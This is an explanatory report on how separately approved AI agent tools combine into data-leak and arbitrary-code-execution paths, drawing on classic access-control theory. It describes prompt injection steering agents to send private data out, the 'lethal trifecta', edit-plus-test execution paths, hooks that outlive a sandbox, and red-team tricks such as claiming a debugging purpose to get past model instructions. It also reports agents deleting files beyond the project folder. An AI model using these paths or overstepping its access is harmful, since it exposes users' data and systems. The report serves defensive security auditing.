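# How narrow agent tools combine into broad execution paths, and how audits find them

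## Tools, permissions and execution paths

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, which are functions that read a file, search the web, send a message or start a program. Agents have spread from programming into healthcare and finance, according to *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

People who set up agents tend to approve tools one at a time. One tool may read a single folder and another may run a single approved command, so each permission looks modest. But the agent holds all of them at once and can feed the result of one tool into the next. Together, the tools can let it do things nobody decided to allow, in the worst case running any program. People in computer security have known about versions of this problem for decades. Language models complicate it because the model chooses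 the order of tool calls during the task, instead of a programmer writing it in advance.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so other software has to turn that text into action. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page from the company that makes the Claude models, breaks the exchange into five steps:

1. The application sends the model the user's request, together with a list of the available tools.
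2. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs.
3. The application runs the tool.
4. The application sends the conversation back to the model with the result attached.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model replies with something other than a tool request, usually a final answer.

The model receives a description of each tool, written by the developer, and later the result of any call, but never the tool's code. Adam and colleagues stress that the interpreter, which performs the call, is an ordinary deterministic program. This makes it a useful place to enforce rules, because its checks run every time, however persuasive the text that the model has just read. However, a simple interpreter checks one call at a time, so it can allow a harmful sequence if each call passes on its own.

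The same loop drives Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that the software appends every tool result to the prompt before it queries the model again, so each new call can draw on what the agent has read. A single turn can include hundreds of calls. His sample configuration has four tools: one for running shell commands, one for planning, one for searching the web, and one for weather forecasts, which the user added.

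The weather forecast arrives through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which separate programs, called servers, offer tools to an agent. Because the servers share a standard, a user can combine tools from developers who don't know of each other. Anthropic released MCP as open source in November 2024, and since December 2025 it has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). In July 2026, MCP's maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of their main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads aren't users, but the standard is plainly in wide use. A typical deployment joins one client to many servers (McCaffrey, 2026), and a server's developer can't know what else a user has connected.

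### Terms

Several terms in this field have both loose everyday meanings and competing technical ones. Most examples below use a hypothetical office assistant, an agent that answers questions about invoices.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A function that an agent can call to read or change something outside the model | Looking up an invoice by number |
| Tool set | All the tools available to one agent in one session, with the services and files they reach | The invoice lookup, a mailbox and a calendar |
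| Permission | An action that someone has explicitly allowed a tool or agent to take | "May read the invoices folder" |
| Capability | An outcome that a tool set can bring about, whether or not anyone granted it as such | A stranger receives copies of the invoices |
| Ambient authority | Power that a program has because of the account or machine it runs on, without anyone handing it over for the task | A card game that could open its player's tax return |
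| Execution path | A sequence of permitted actions that ends in a program running | Saving a spreadsheet with a macro (a small program inside it), then opening it |
| Arbitrary code execution | The ability to run any program of one's choosing, with the rights of the account that runs it | Sitting down at a colleague's unlocked computer |
| Least privilege | The rule that a component gets only the rights its task needs | A payroll login that opens payroll and nothing else |
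| Sandbox | An environment that restricts which files, processes and networks a program can reach | A browser tab that cannot read the documents folder |
| Helper service | A shared service that supports the agent's work, such as a package mirror or a cache | A local copy of a software library, which saves a trip to the internet |
| Intended use | The written list of outcomes that a tool set exists to produce | "Answer invoice questions; book meetings" |
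| Capability map | An audit's record of every outcome the tool set can reach, and by which tools | "Invoice text can leave the company: lookup, then mailbox" |

### What a tool may do and what a tool set can do

An agent might have one tool that reads files in the user's private folder and returns the text to the model, and another that sends a message to any address but cannot open files. With only the first tool, the agent can bring private text into the conversation but cannot send it to anyone. With only the second, it has nothing private to send beyond what the user typed. With both, it can read a private file and send the contents to a stranger in two calls, even though nobody granted it permission to do this and neither tool has a bug or exceeds its own permission.

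Whatever a tool returns goes into the prompt, and anything in the prompt can appear in the inputs of the next call, so data can pass between two tools even if no engineer connected them. An agent with twenty tools has 190 pairs of tools, not counting sequences of three or more.

Security researchers drew the underlying distinction long before there were language models to apply it to. Writing in 2003, Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, separate permission from authority. Permission covers what a program may do to the objects it can access directly. Authority covers every effect it can cause, including effects that come about through permitted dealings with other programs. In their illustration Alice may read a file and may talk to Bob, who has no permission to read it. If Alice sends Bob copies, Bob has the authority to read the file all the same. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues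 (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, later proposed formal definitions of both notions. Authority in this sense is, near enough, the capability of a tool set. (Confusingly, Miller and Shapiro's own school of security engineering uses "capability" for something else, a reference that lets a program reach an object.)

In an agent, the model plays Alice's role. Whether Bob gets the text depends on Alice's behaviour as well as on the permissions, and few people would want to rely on predicting a language model's behaviour to protect a private folder. Miller and Shapiro describe how to avoid that prediction by reasoning from the arrangement of permissions alone. If no chain of permitted steps leads from the private folder to the outside, the text cannot leave through the tools, whatever the model does. If a chain exists, the text might leave, but the permissions alone are not enough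 to tell whether it will. They considered this analysis too conservative in general because it treats every program as hostile, but that assumption seems about right for a model that regularly reads strangers' text.

The principle of least privilege has the same ambiguity. Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether the principle, as Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated it in 1975, means least permission or least authority, and they consider the difference enormous. The file reader and the message sender each pass a permissions review because each has only the permissions its own job requires. A reviewer finds the problem only by asking what outcomes the two tools can produce together.

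Asking users to approve each tool call doesn't stop narrow tools from combining into broad execution paths either. The Model Context Protocol specification requires the host application to obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, but states that the protocol itself cannot enforce this. Even if every host complied, a user might approve "read this file" and then "send this message" without considering what the two allow together. Adam and colleagues add that people stop paying attention to these prompts when they see many of them.

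### Paths that move data and paths that run programs

The reader and the sender together form a path that moves data. Other combinations let the agent run programs. For example, one tool can save text to a file, and another can run a single approved command that executes whatever the file contains. An agent with both tools can run any program it can write.

The rest of this report focuses on execution paths, because a running program inherits every right of the account that runs it, while a data path can carry only what its tools can reach. Miller and Shapiro illustrate a program's wider reach with the card game Solitaire, which only needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game. On common operating systems, it runs with all of the user's authority, so it could search the user's email and sell what it finds without breaking any of the system's rules.

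One reason programs hold more rights than they need is the way they receive their instructions. A user who runs the Unix copy command gives it two file names. The command must then open those files itself, so it needs permission to open every file the user might name. If the user's shell opened the two files first and passed them to the command, the command would need no other rights. Operating systems support both methods, but they still start ordinary programs with the full rights of the user's account.

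An execution path therefore bypasses restrictions on the individual tools. Even if the file reader remains confined to one folder, the new program can read every folder that the account can read, open its own network connections and start further programs. These actions don't pass through the interpreter as tool calls, so no check on tool calls applies to them.

The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, released in November 2025, warns of "arbitrary data access and code execution paths", and the July 2026 draft uses the same words. The draft also tells developers to treat tools themselves as arbitrary code execution, since a tool is somebody else's program and its description may be wrong. In a small example from Adam and colleagues, a tool's description says only that it writes a file, but the tool also sends the name of the call and the size of the text to a metrics service. A reviewer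 who read only the descriptions would miss this.

A sandbox can stop an execution path partway, provided that it contains the program being run. Bolin described Codex's sandbox in January 2026 as applying only to the built-in shell tool, while tools from MCP servers had to supply their own safeguards. A program started through such a server would have had the server's rights. Putting the entire agent in a sealed environment closes that gap, but it also keeps the agent's useful effects inside. Adam and colleagues expect users to turn off blanket restrictions, such as a ban on network access, as soon as these interfere with work.

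### How a path comes into use

A tool set can contain a dangerous execution path that the agent never uses. The agent takes such a path only if an outsider steers it there or it finds the path while working on its own task.

An outsider can use prompt injection, which places text in material the agent reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. For example, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains a sentence claiming that the user also wants private data sent to a certain address. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that there is a good chance the model will comply. The user's request and the page's text reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and models cannot reliably tell which parts carry the user's authority. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack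 in which a database runs a visitor's text as a command. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) calls the attack indirect when the instruction arrives in outside content such as an email, a code repository or the result of a tool call.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its own safety rules. Willison thinks this confusion is harmful because developers who mistake injection for a kind of jailbreak assume it can only embarrass the model's vendor, and so ignore it. But when an agent has tools, injected text can make it take actions with the user's permissions. Willison describes such an agent as a confused deputy, the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its own authority.

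By mid-2025 there was ample evidence that this works on real products. Willison listed fourteen systems in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of data theft between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's Bard. He added three more from the weeks before he wrote. These were researchers' demonstrations, so the list doesn't show how often criminals succeed. Vendors fixed almost all of the holes promptly, usually by closing the channel through which the data left. This broke the combination but didn't make the model any harder to manipulate. A user who combines tools from several makers has no single vendor to do this for them.

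The second way needs no attacker. Adam and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and then to publish the project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The file contains a private key, in effect a password for programs. One tool copies the file and another publishes it, which makes the key public. The researchers observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They give no failure rate, so the case shows that such a leak can happen but little about how often. It is also a data path, and the agent "found" it only in a mild sense, by following the user's instructions. A filter that looks for malicious instructions would still have missed the leak, because the task contained none.

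### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025 Willison named the most familiar dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta". An agent has it when its tools give it access to private data, expose it to untrusted content, and let it communicate externally. An attacker who can get text in front of such an agent can make it send them the private data.

The three parts are easier to collect than they sound. A mailbox tool supplies both private data and untrusted content, since anyone can write to the address. A tool that loads an image from a web address can serve as the outbound channel, because the request can carry data out, and so can a link that the user clicks. Willison points to GitHub's own MCP server, which held all three parts. It could read public issues that any stranger might have filed, read private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it had read.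 He faults MCP for encouraging users to mix tools from different sources. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) have since cited the trifecta in a March 2026 post about the labels that describe a tool's behaviour. They write that the interactions between labels determine how risky a tool is in a given session. For example, a tool that sends messages can be harmless until it is added to a session that already has private data and untrusted content.

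The trifecta is a limited test for tool sets because it describes how an outsider steals data. In the Brown researchers' example, publishing the key required only two of the three parts, private data and a way out. Execution paths cause a worse problem for anyone who counts parts from a list of tools. An agent might be able to read untrusted web pages and have an execution path, but have no tool for reading private files or sending messages. Its tool list includes only one of the three parts, but the program at the end of the path can read the account's files and, unless a sandbox blocks the network, send them out.

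## A compiler, a billing file and the theory of combined rights

Combined rights caused trouble long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. He calls it a "nearly true story" because he changed some inessential details.

### How the compiler overwrote the billing file

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. It was stored in a system directory called SYSX. Users could name a file where the compiler would write optional debugging output. Tymshare wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so its engineers made the compiler record statistics in a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory.

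SYSX also contained the billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler requested write access to that file. The operating system granted it because the compiler had a license for SYSX, and the compiler wrote its output over the billing information.

Every access check passed. The user had the right to run the compiler and to choose an output file, and the compiler had the right to write in SYSX. The operating system didn't check whether the user could write to the billing file, because the request came from the compiler. Hardy doesn't say whether the user meant harm, but the mechanism is the same either way.

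Hardy looked for a line of code to blame and couldn't find one. The compiler could have refused file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could have refused names in SYSX, but that name didn't exist when programmers wrote this part of the compiler, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. Refusing the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to update the compiler for each new one. The output code was correct until somebody added the license for an unrelated purpose. To notice the problem, that person would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. An agent's existing tools can go wrong in the same way when someone adds another.

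Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because its authority came from two sources. The user lent it their rights by running it, and the license gave it rights over SYSX. It was supposed to use the user's rights for debugging output and the license for statistics, but it could not specify to the operating system which one to apply. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which authority to use for a request. If the compiler had used the user's authority to open the billing file, the request would have failed. However, some applications soon needed more than two hats, and programs also needed authority over things other than files.

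Current agent software has a similar gap. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that the default settings of common agent frameworks still treat making a tool available as the same thing as authorizing its use. An agent with a payment tool may be able to pay anyone, no matter whose text prompted the payment.

The license also broke the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder had included among their design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. The compiler needed to write one file but received rights over a directory. A license for the statistics file alone would have saved the billing records. It would not have removed the confusion, because a user could still have wiped the statistics by naming that file as the output file. Another of the 1975 principles, least common mechanism, advises designers to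 minimize the machinery that many users share and all depend on, such as Tymshare's compiler. These principles help designers avoid trouble, but they don't provide a test for whether a given arrangement of rights is dangerous.

### The safety question

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, looked for such a test. They describe a system by a table called an access matrix. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. (Subjects also count as objects, so they have columns too.) Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. In one of their examples, a process called Sam creates two files, then lets a process called Joe execute one and read the other:

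| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

A fixed set of commands changes the matrix. Each command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, performs a few basic operations, such as entering a right, deleting one or creating a new subject. For example, one command tests whether Sam owns a file and, if he does, enters "read" in Joe's cell for that file.

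The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can put a given right in a cell that lacked it. Harrison and colleagues call this a leak, although a leak can be harmless, and any useful system lets people share some rights. Sam can always share his own files, so they recommend deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before asking the question. If an agent's auditor deletes the language model as trustworthy, the answer may be reassuring only because the analysis leaves out the component most likely to misuse a right.

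They proved that the safety question is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system and every starting matrix. A program could try all sequences of commands, shortest first, and would eventually find a leak if one existed. If none existed, the program might run forever, and the person running it might never know whether there was still a leak to find.

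The proof uses access rights to simulate a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. No algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues represent each cell of the tape by a subject. Each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order, and its rights over itself record the symbol in its cell. One more right marks the machine's position and current state. Each move of the machine becomes a command that tests for some rights, deletes them and adds others. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, so an algorithm for the safety question would also solve this unsolvable problem.

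The theorem rules out a universal method, but someone may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare this to the ambiguity of grammars. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but people can prove that the grammar of a particular programming language is unambiguous.

They also found restricted cases in which an algorithm exists. In one, every command performs a single basic operation, but they admit that such systems are unrealistic. In their model of Unix, even creating a file takes two operations, one to create it and one to record its owner. In another case, the system never creates new subjects or objects. The matrix then has a finite number of possible states, so a search must end, but it may take far too long. A matrix with five rows, ten columns and three kinds of right has 2¹⁵⁰ possible states, more than 10⁴⁵.

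Harrison and Ruzzo later studied systems in which nobody can delete anything. Bishop reports in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* that the question remains undecidable for these systems even if each command tests for at most two rights, but becomes decidable if each tests for only one. Commands that require two rights together are therefore enough to rule out a general algorithm for such systems, and audits of combinations are concerned with exactly these commands.

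The question is hard to state precisely. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the 1976 paper, although its main result stands. One was the assumption that an analysis of single-operation systems can ignore deletions. Under the paper's formal definition, a right leaks when a command enters it in a cell that lacked it just before, so removing a right and then restoring it counts as a leak. Tripunitara and Li think Harrison and colleagues most likely meant to compare with the starting matrix. They also distinguish three versions of the question: whether anyone can gain a right, whether anyone can gain it over a particular object, and whether a particular subject can gain it over a particular object. An auditor usually cares about the third, such as whether this agent can ever write to this file if it cannot do so at the start,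 and that version is also undecidable in general.

### The take-grant model

Researchers restricted the rules so that an algorithm could always find an answer. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, begin with the many stories of "secure" systems that people broke within hours, and observe that protection rules can look simple and still "interact in extremely complex ways". The take-grant model replaces the arbitrary commands of Harrison and colleagues with four fixed rules. Lipton and Snyder (1977) gave a fast test for it in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*.

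The model represents a system as a graph. Its nodes are active subjects and passive objects, and an arrow from one node to another lists the rights that the first has over the second. Besides ordinary rights such as read and write, there are two special ones, take and grant. Only subjects can apply the rules:

- **Take:** if X has the take right over Y, X can acquire any right that Y has over Z.
- **Grant:** if X has the grant right over Y, X can give Y any right that X has over Z.
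- **Create:** X can create a new node, with whatever rights over it X chooses.
- **Remove:** X can delete its own rights over another node.

Suppose an agent has the take right over a helper, and the helper can write to a file:

```
agent --take--> helper --write--> file
```

At the start the agent has no rights over the file. It applies the take rule once, acquiring the helper's write right, and the graph gains a new arrow:

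```
agent --write--> file
```

In a real system, the take right might be permission to read the helper's settings, if they include the password the helper uses to write to the file. A reviewer who checked only the agent's rights over the file would find none.

The agent can also gain access if the first arrow is reversed, so that the helper has the take right over the agent. The agent creates a new node to serve as a drop box, with take and grant rights over it. The helper takes the grant right over the drop box from the agent and uses it to give the drop box the helper's own right to write to the file. The agent then takes that right from the drop box. This needs the helper's cooperation, but no further permission from anyone.

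The direction of take and grant arrows between cooperating subjects therefore doesn't matter, which makes the test simple. If every node that can pass rights along is a subject, the agent can gain write access to the file exactly when some subject already has it and a chain of take or grant arrows, pointing in any direction, links the agent to that subject. An algorithm can start at the agent, follow those arrows, mark each subject it reaches, and check whether any of them can write to the file. Its running time grows linearly with the number of nodes and arrows. Passive objects complicate the conditions, but Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, notes that the test remains linear. It stays linear even though subjects can create any number of new nodes.

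The test assumes that every subject cooperates, which may be too pessimistic. Snyder therefore asks when someone can steal a right, meaning obtain it without any original owner granting it. He also works out the smallest number of subjects that must act. In the first example, the agent can steal write access on its own, even if the helper does nothing. In the reversed example, both must act and the helper has to grant its right, so this is not theft. An auditor would fix the first arrangement before the second. The second could still be unsafe if the helper is another agent that follows instructions in the text it reads.

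The models don't capture what went wrong in the Tymshare accident. The user never gained the right to write to the billing file, because the compiler did the writing. A test that only tracks who ends up with which right would find nothing wrong. Agents usually work this way too, since a tool uses its own rights when the agent calls it and doesn't transfer them to the agent.

Bishop addresses part of this with separate rules for the flow of information. If an agent can write to a request queue, and a helper can read the queue and write to a file, Bishop's rules combine these steps into a flow from the agent to the file, although no right is transferred. Harrison and colleagues represent indirect access with a command that enters a right and immediately deletes it, so that its brief appearance counts as a leak. Either method works only if the person building the model knows about the indirect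 access and includes it.

### Tokens that carry the right to use them

Hardy thought the remedy was to change how programs refer to things. In most operating systems, a program names a file with a piece of text, which anyone can learn or guess, and the system separately looks up whether the program may open the file. Capability security replaces the name with a token that identifies the object and carries the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls such a token an "unforgeable ticket". The idea probably goes back to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, according to the blog Habitat Chronicles (2017).

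With tokens, Tymshare's compiler would have held one for the statistics file and received another from the user for the debugging output. The user would have had no token for the billing file to pass on. The user also couldn't have tricked the compiler into overwriting its own statistics, because the compiler would have written debugging output only through the user's token. It would not have needed to choose between its own authority and the user's, since each token specifies which authority it uses. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this property "no designation without authority". They argue that systems built on access lists, which are stored with each object and record who may use it, cannot have this property.

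Tokens also make it easier to see where rights can spread. If Alice wants to give Bob access to Carol, she must already have a token for each of them. A group of programs with no connection to the outside therefore cannot gain one by passing tokens among themselves. Miller and colleagues also answer critics who object that nobody can take a token back once a program holds it. They say Alice can give Bob a token for a go-between that forwards his messages to Carol, and later switch the go-between off, which leaves Bob with a token that no longer does anything.

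Hardy reports that his token-based systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems built on access lists, because tokens replaced many separate mechanisms. He was a senior architect at Key Logic, which built one of these systems, so he is describing his own work. He also warns that when systems added tokens to traditional mechanisms, the combined disadvantages sometimes outweighed the benefits. Designers who add tokens to existing agent software may face the same problem.

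Tokens do not help much when one program legitimately needs two rights that are dangerous together. An agent that reads private files and sends messages could hold a separate token for each job, both as narrow as the work allows, and still leak a file without anyone confusing whose authority it was using. Separate tokens for writing a file and running it would also leave the execution path open. Miller and colleagues quote an objection from researchers on Java security, who wrote that code with a token "must be trusted to care for it properly". They reply that a system can prevent untrusted programs from reaching each other. That addresses the worry about tokens spreading, but it does not help here because the same program already holds both tokens.

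A language model makes this worse. In Hardy's repaired compiler, a programmer would have decided once that statistics go to one token and debugging output to the other, whereas an agent's model makes such choices again during each task. Tokens can limit which objects the agent can affect, but they can't ensure that it acts for the user's purposes. Some run-time designs for agents therefore combine ideas from capability security with rules about where data came from and where it may go.

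### What an audit has to simplify

An auditor who wants a guaranteed answer has to simplify, and the choice of simplification can determine what the audit finds. The take-grant model is fast because it has only four rules, but none of them covers a command that executes whatever is in a certain file. An audit of agent tools needs its own rules for such steps, and each added rule may slow the audit or even remove the guarantee of an answer. Extending a simple model can still work. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis at Purdue University, proposed three extensions to the take-grant model, used them to examine an existing computer system for weaknesses, and derived ways to fix them.

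Another approach is to ask a narrower question, such as whether a network has a "cascade" problem, in which individually approved computers become unsafe once connected. An opponent may be able to pass data improperly across such a network without defeating any single computer rated strong enough to guard that data. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) gives an algorithm for finding this problem. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of computers and links, but with the square of the number of data classes. An auditor who groups files into a few classes, such as public and private, can therefore check a much larger network than one who tracks every file separately. However, the analysis no longer distinguishes between files in the same class.

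A simplified model can produce false alarms, which waste the auditor's time, if it includes steps the real system doesn't allow. If it omits real steps, it can make a dangerous tool set look safe, which is usually the worse mistake in a security audit. Bishop makes a related distinction between "safe", which describes an abstract model, and "secure", which also requires the real system to implement that model correctly. An algorithm can give a provably correct answer about a graph that leaves out what a tool actually does.

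Once an agent can run arbitrary code, an auditor can cautiously assume that the code will use every right of the account that runs it, except those a sandbox blocks. This overstates what most programs would do, but it lets the auditor check one account and its sandbox instead of predicting what each program might do.

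## A coding agent that may edit files and run the tests

Coding agents usually have good reason both to write files and to run them, because they write code and then test it.

Suppose a coding agent maintains an online shop and has three tools. The first reads files in the project folder, and the second edits them. The third runs the project's test suite, a collection of small programs that call parts of the shop's code and check the results. This third tool takes no inputs and always issues the same command, which starts a test runner, a program that finds the tests and executes them.

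A user complains that orders of exactly $100 miss a discount that should start at $100. The agent fixes this as follows:

1. It reads the pricing code and finds a comparison that excludes $100.
2. It corrects the comparison and adds a test for an order of exactly $100.
3. It runs the tests. The test runner executes the new test, which calls the corrected code, and reports a pass.

In the last step, the computer ran a program the agent had just written. This was normal use of the test runner, but it would also have run a test that searched the user's private documents. It can't reject such a test as out of place, because real tests often open files, start other programs and contact servers.

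Editing and testing together therefore amount to arbitrary code execution with the test runner's rights:

```
agent --edits--> project code --test runner executes--> any program
```

A reviewer would not find a shell, the program that runs typed commands, in the tool list. A log of commands wouldn't help either, because it would contain the same test command whether the agent had fixed a discount calculation or copied a password.

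The test runner's output also goes back to the model, so a test that prints a file from outside the project puts the contents into the conversation, even if the read tool would have refused to open that file.

The take-grant model needs one extra rule for this step. If an agent can write to a file and cause a program to execute it, the agent effectively has all of that program's rights.

Ark, a teaching agent of 1,471 lines described in Valente's *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), comes very close to this example. Its tools list, read and search files, run the tests, and finish the task by proposing a patch, which is a set of edits. Ark always runs the same test command, and Valente says this reduces the risks of arbitrary command execution. The fixed command stops the model from choosing a different one, but it doesn't limit what the tests do after the agent has edited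 them. Ark also keeps its file tools inside a temporary copy of the project, but a test can open files elsewhere on the machine without using those tools. None of the five safeguards Valente lists confines the test process itself.

Ark does interrupt the path by showing the user each patch before applying it, so a person can read the new code before any test executes it. This check is realistic for the tasks in Valente's benchmark, which involve changes to about two to four short files, but much less so for an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in a turn.

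### What the test runner can reach

The harm that arbitrary code execution can do depends on the rights of the account that runs the code. On a disposable machine with no passwords and no network, a malicious test could do little beyond ruining a copy of the project, but on a developer's laptop, the test runner normally has the developer's ambient authority.

That usually includes credentials, the passwords and keys that open cloud services and code repositories. Developers keep them in files or in environment variables, which are settings that a program passes on to the programs it starts. Even a sandbox may leave them readable. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the built-in sandbox of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, by default lets commands write only to the project folder but read almost the whole computer, including common credential files. The commands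 also inherit environment variables, including any credentials stored in them. Users can block both by changing the settings.

The account can usually reach the network too. A program could send whatever it finds to a stranger's server, or open a connection that lets the stranger control it directly. It could also contact services on the same machine. Anthropic warns about the control channel of Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, because a program that can use that channel effectively has access to the whole host machine.

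Finally, the account can open the developer's other projects, so a test for the shop could read or change an unrelated client's code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) includes users' reports of coding agents destroying files. In one report, the Codex app for Windows deleted more than 370 GB outside the project folder while it had full access, and at least eight other users described similar losses. These reports are the users' own, and the deletions may not have involved tests, but they suggest that an agent can reach files outside the project folder unless something enforces that limit.

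### Lists of approved commands

Some agents have a more general tool that runs any command whose program is on an approved list. Agno, a framework for building agents, supplies one. Its documentation page *Coding* warns that an approved program still runs with the file, environment and network permissions of the process that started it.

A list of approved program names doesn't limit what runs, because it applies only to the program the agent starts directly, not to anything that program starts. An approved program may execute code from the project, as a test runner does. It may also let its user start another program, as many text editors do, or load a settings file that names programs to start.

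Unix administrators have long had the same problem with sudo, a program that lets a user run selected commands with another account's rights, often the administrator's. *Sudo in Linux* (Steve T, 2008), a message to the sudo mailing list, quotes the manual's warning about "shell escapes": once sudo starts a program, "that program is free to do whatever it pleases, including run other programs". The manual's examples include editors, mail programs and pagers for scrolling through long text. An administrator who lets a user edit one file through sudo in an ordinary editor may therefore have given that user a shell with full rights over the machine.

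On many systems, sudo can be set to stop an approved program from starting others, but this would do little to contain a coding agent. A test runner can execute the agent's code inside its own process, without starting another program, and many legitimate test suites need to start other programs anyway.

Filters that check the text of commands have repeatedly failed to stop determined attackers, and lecture slides from UT Austin describe them as guardrails against accidents. A guide from the University of Vermont distinguishes two routes to the same files: the agent's file tools, and shell commands and the programs they start. A rule that stops the read tool from opening a key file blocks only the first route. Claude Code can block both if its sandbox is on, because it copies the rules for file tools into the sandbox's settings.

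### Files that other programs act on

Removing the test tool would break the path in the shop example, but the edit tool alone might still provide another. Many programs load configuration files, and some of these files name further programs to run. The edit tool treats such a file as ordinary text, but a different program later reads the file and acts on it with its own rights.

A shell's startup file works this way, because the shell executes it whenever the user opens a terminal. Coding agents have added more such files. A hook is a command the agent software runs when a certain event occurs, such as the user submitting a prompt. The settings for a local MCP server include the command that starts it. Projects may also contain instruction files, which give the agent standing advice. Even if such a file is plain text, an attacker who changes it can influence the agent in every later session.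 NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns about all of these, and says that a malicious hook in a shared repository can affect everyone who copies it.

Configuration files can also extend an execution path beyond a sandbox. A sandboxed program may edit a project file that it has permission to change. After it exits, a program outside the sandbox may read the file and run whatever it names. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, while MCP servers and hooks run directly on the user's machine. It warns that even when a stronger sandbox encloses the entire agent, a session that can write to certain configuration files can leave behind hooks or servers that run without a sandbox at the next launch.

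The usual defence is to make these files read-only, even in a folder the agent may otherwise edit. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists several folders that Codex protects this way, including those that hold its own settings and those of Git, the version-control program. Git's settings can also name programs to run, which is how a file server and a Git server became dangerous together. Claude Code's sandbox also stops commands from rewriting its settings files.

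Protecting every such file is hard. On Linux, the stronger Anthropic sandbox lists the files to protect when it starts, so it misses configuration files in any repository the agent creates or downloads later. Anthropic tells users that, after an unattended run, they should review what the session created. On macOS, the sandbox avoids this gap by checking each write as it happens.

### What NVIDIA's red team found

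A red team attacks systems with their owner's permission to find weaknesses. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, has one for AI, which published guidance on sandboxes in January 2026 and findings from its tests in July. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* covers six months of work on agents that ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. People used most of them through chat. When an agent proved exploitable, the team typically found the same problems:

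- The agent lacked access control. Several agents held individual users' credentials but took requests from any authorized user of the internal network. This was the most common failure.
- The agent's tools enabled arbitrary code execution.
- Nothing restricted outbound network connections.
- The agent could read secrets, such as passwords and access tokens, in plain text.

The team's conclusion about code execution matches the shop example. It considers commands that run tests or install packages equivalent to arbitrary command execution once an attacker can influence their input. Some developers use a second language model to review commands, but it tends to approve test and install commands because they are a normal part of programming. The team also found that agents without any command tool often had unexpected execution paths through their tools for reading and writing files.

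Network restrictions made the team's attacks slower and less reliable, because the testers had to do everything through the agent instead of connecting to its machine. But the testers still obtained secrets by persuading agents to reveal credentials in the chat, a channel the restrictions allowed. The most common defence they met was instructions telling the model to avoid risky behaviour. NVIDIA reports that three general techniques reliably defeat such instructions, one of which is to claim a legitimate purpose, such as debugging.

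This evidence is practitioner experience, and NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents it assessed or how often each attack worked. The list of failures comes only from agents that proved exploitable, so it doesn't show how many others had the same failures but withstood the team's attacks. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest, since it recommends its own sandbox, OpenShell, alongside Docker. Still, the team attacked agents built for real work, and other vendors' documentation describes several of the same mechanisms.

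The January guidance divides controls into those the team considers mandatory and those it recommends. The last column shows how each control applies to the shop's coding agent.

| Control | Status | Effect on the shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Block network connections except to known, approved destinations | Mandatory | A test cannot send data to an arbitrary server |
| Block writes outside the workspace, here the project folder | Mandatory | A test cannot alter the shell's startup file or another project |
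| Block writes to configuration files everywhere | Mandatory | The edit tool and the tests cannot plant a hook |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | A test cannot open other projects or credential files |
| Sandbox the whole programming environment, with its hooks and MCP servers | Recommended | A program that starts through a hook stays confined |
| Run the sandbox in a virtual machine with its own operating-system core | Recommended | A flaw in the host's core is harder to exploit |
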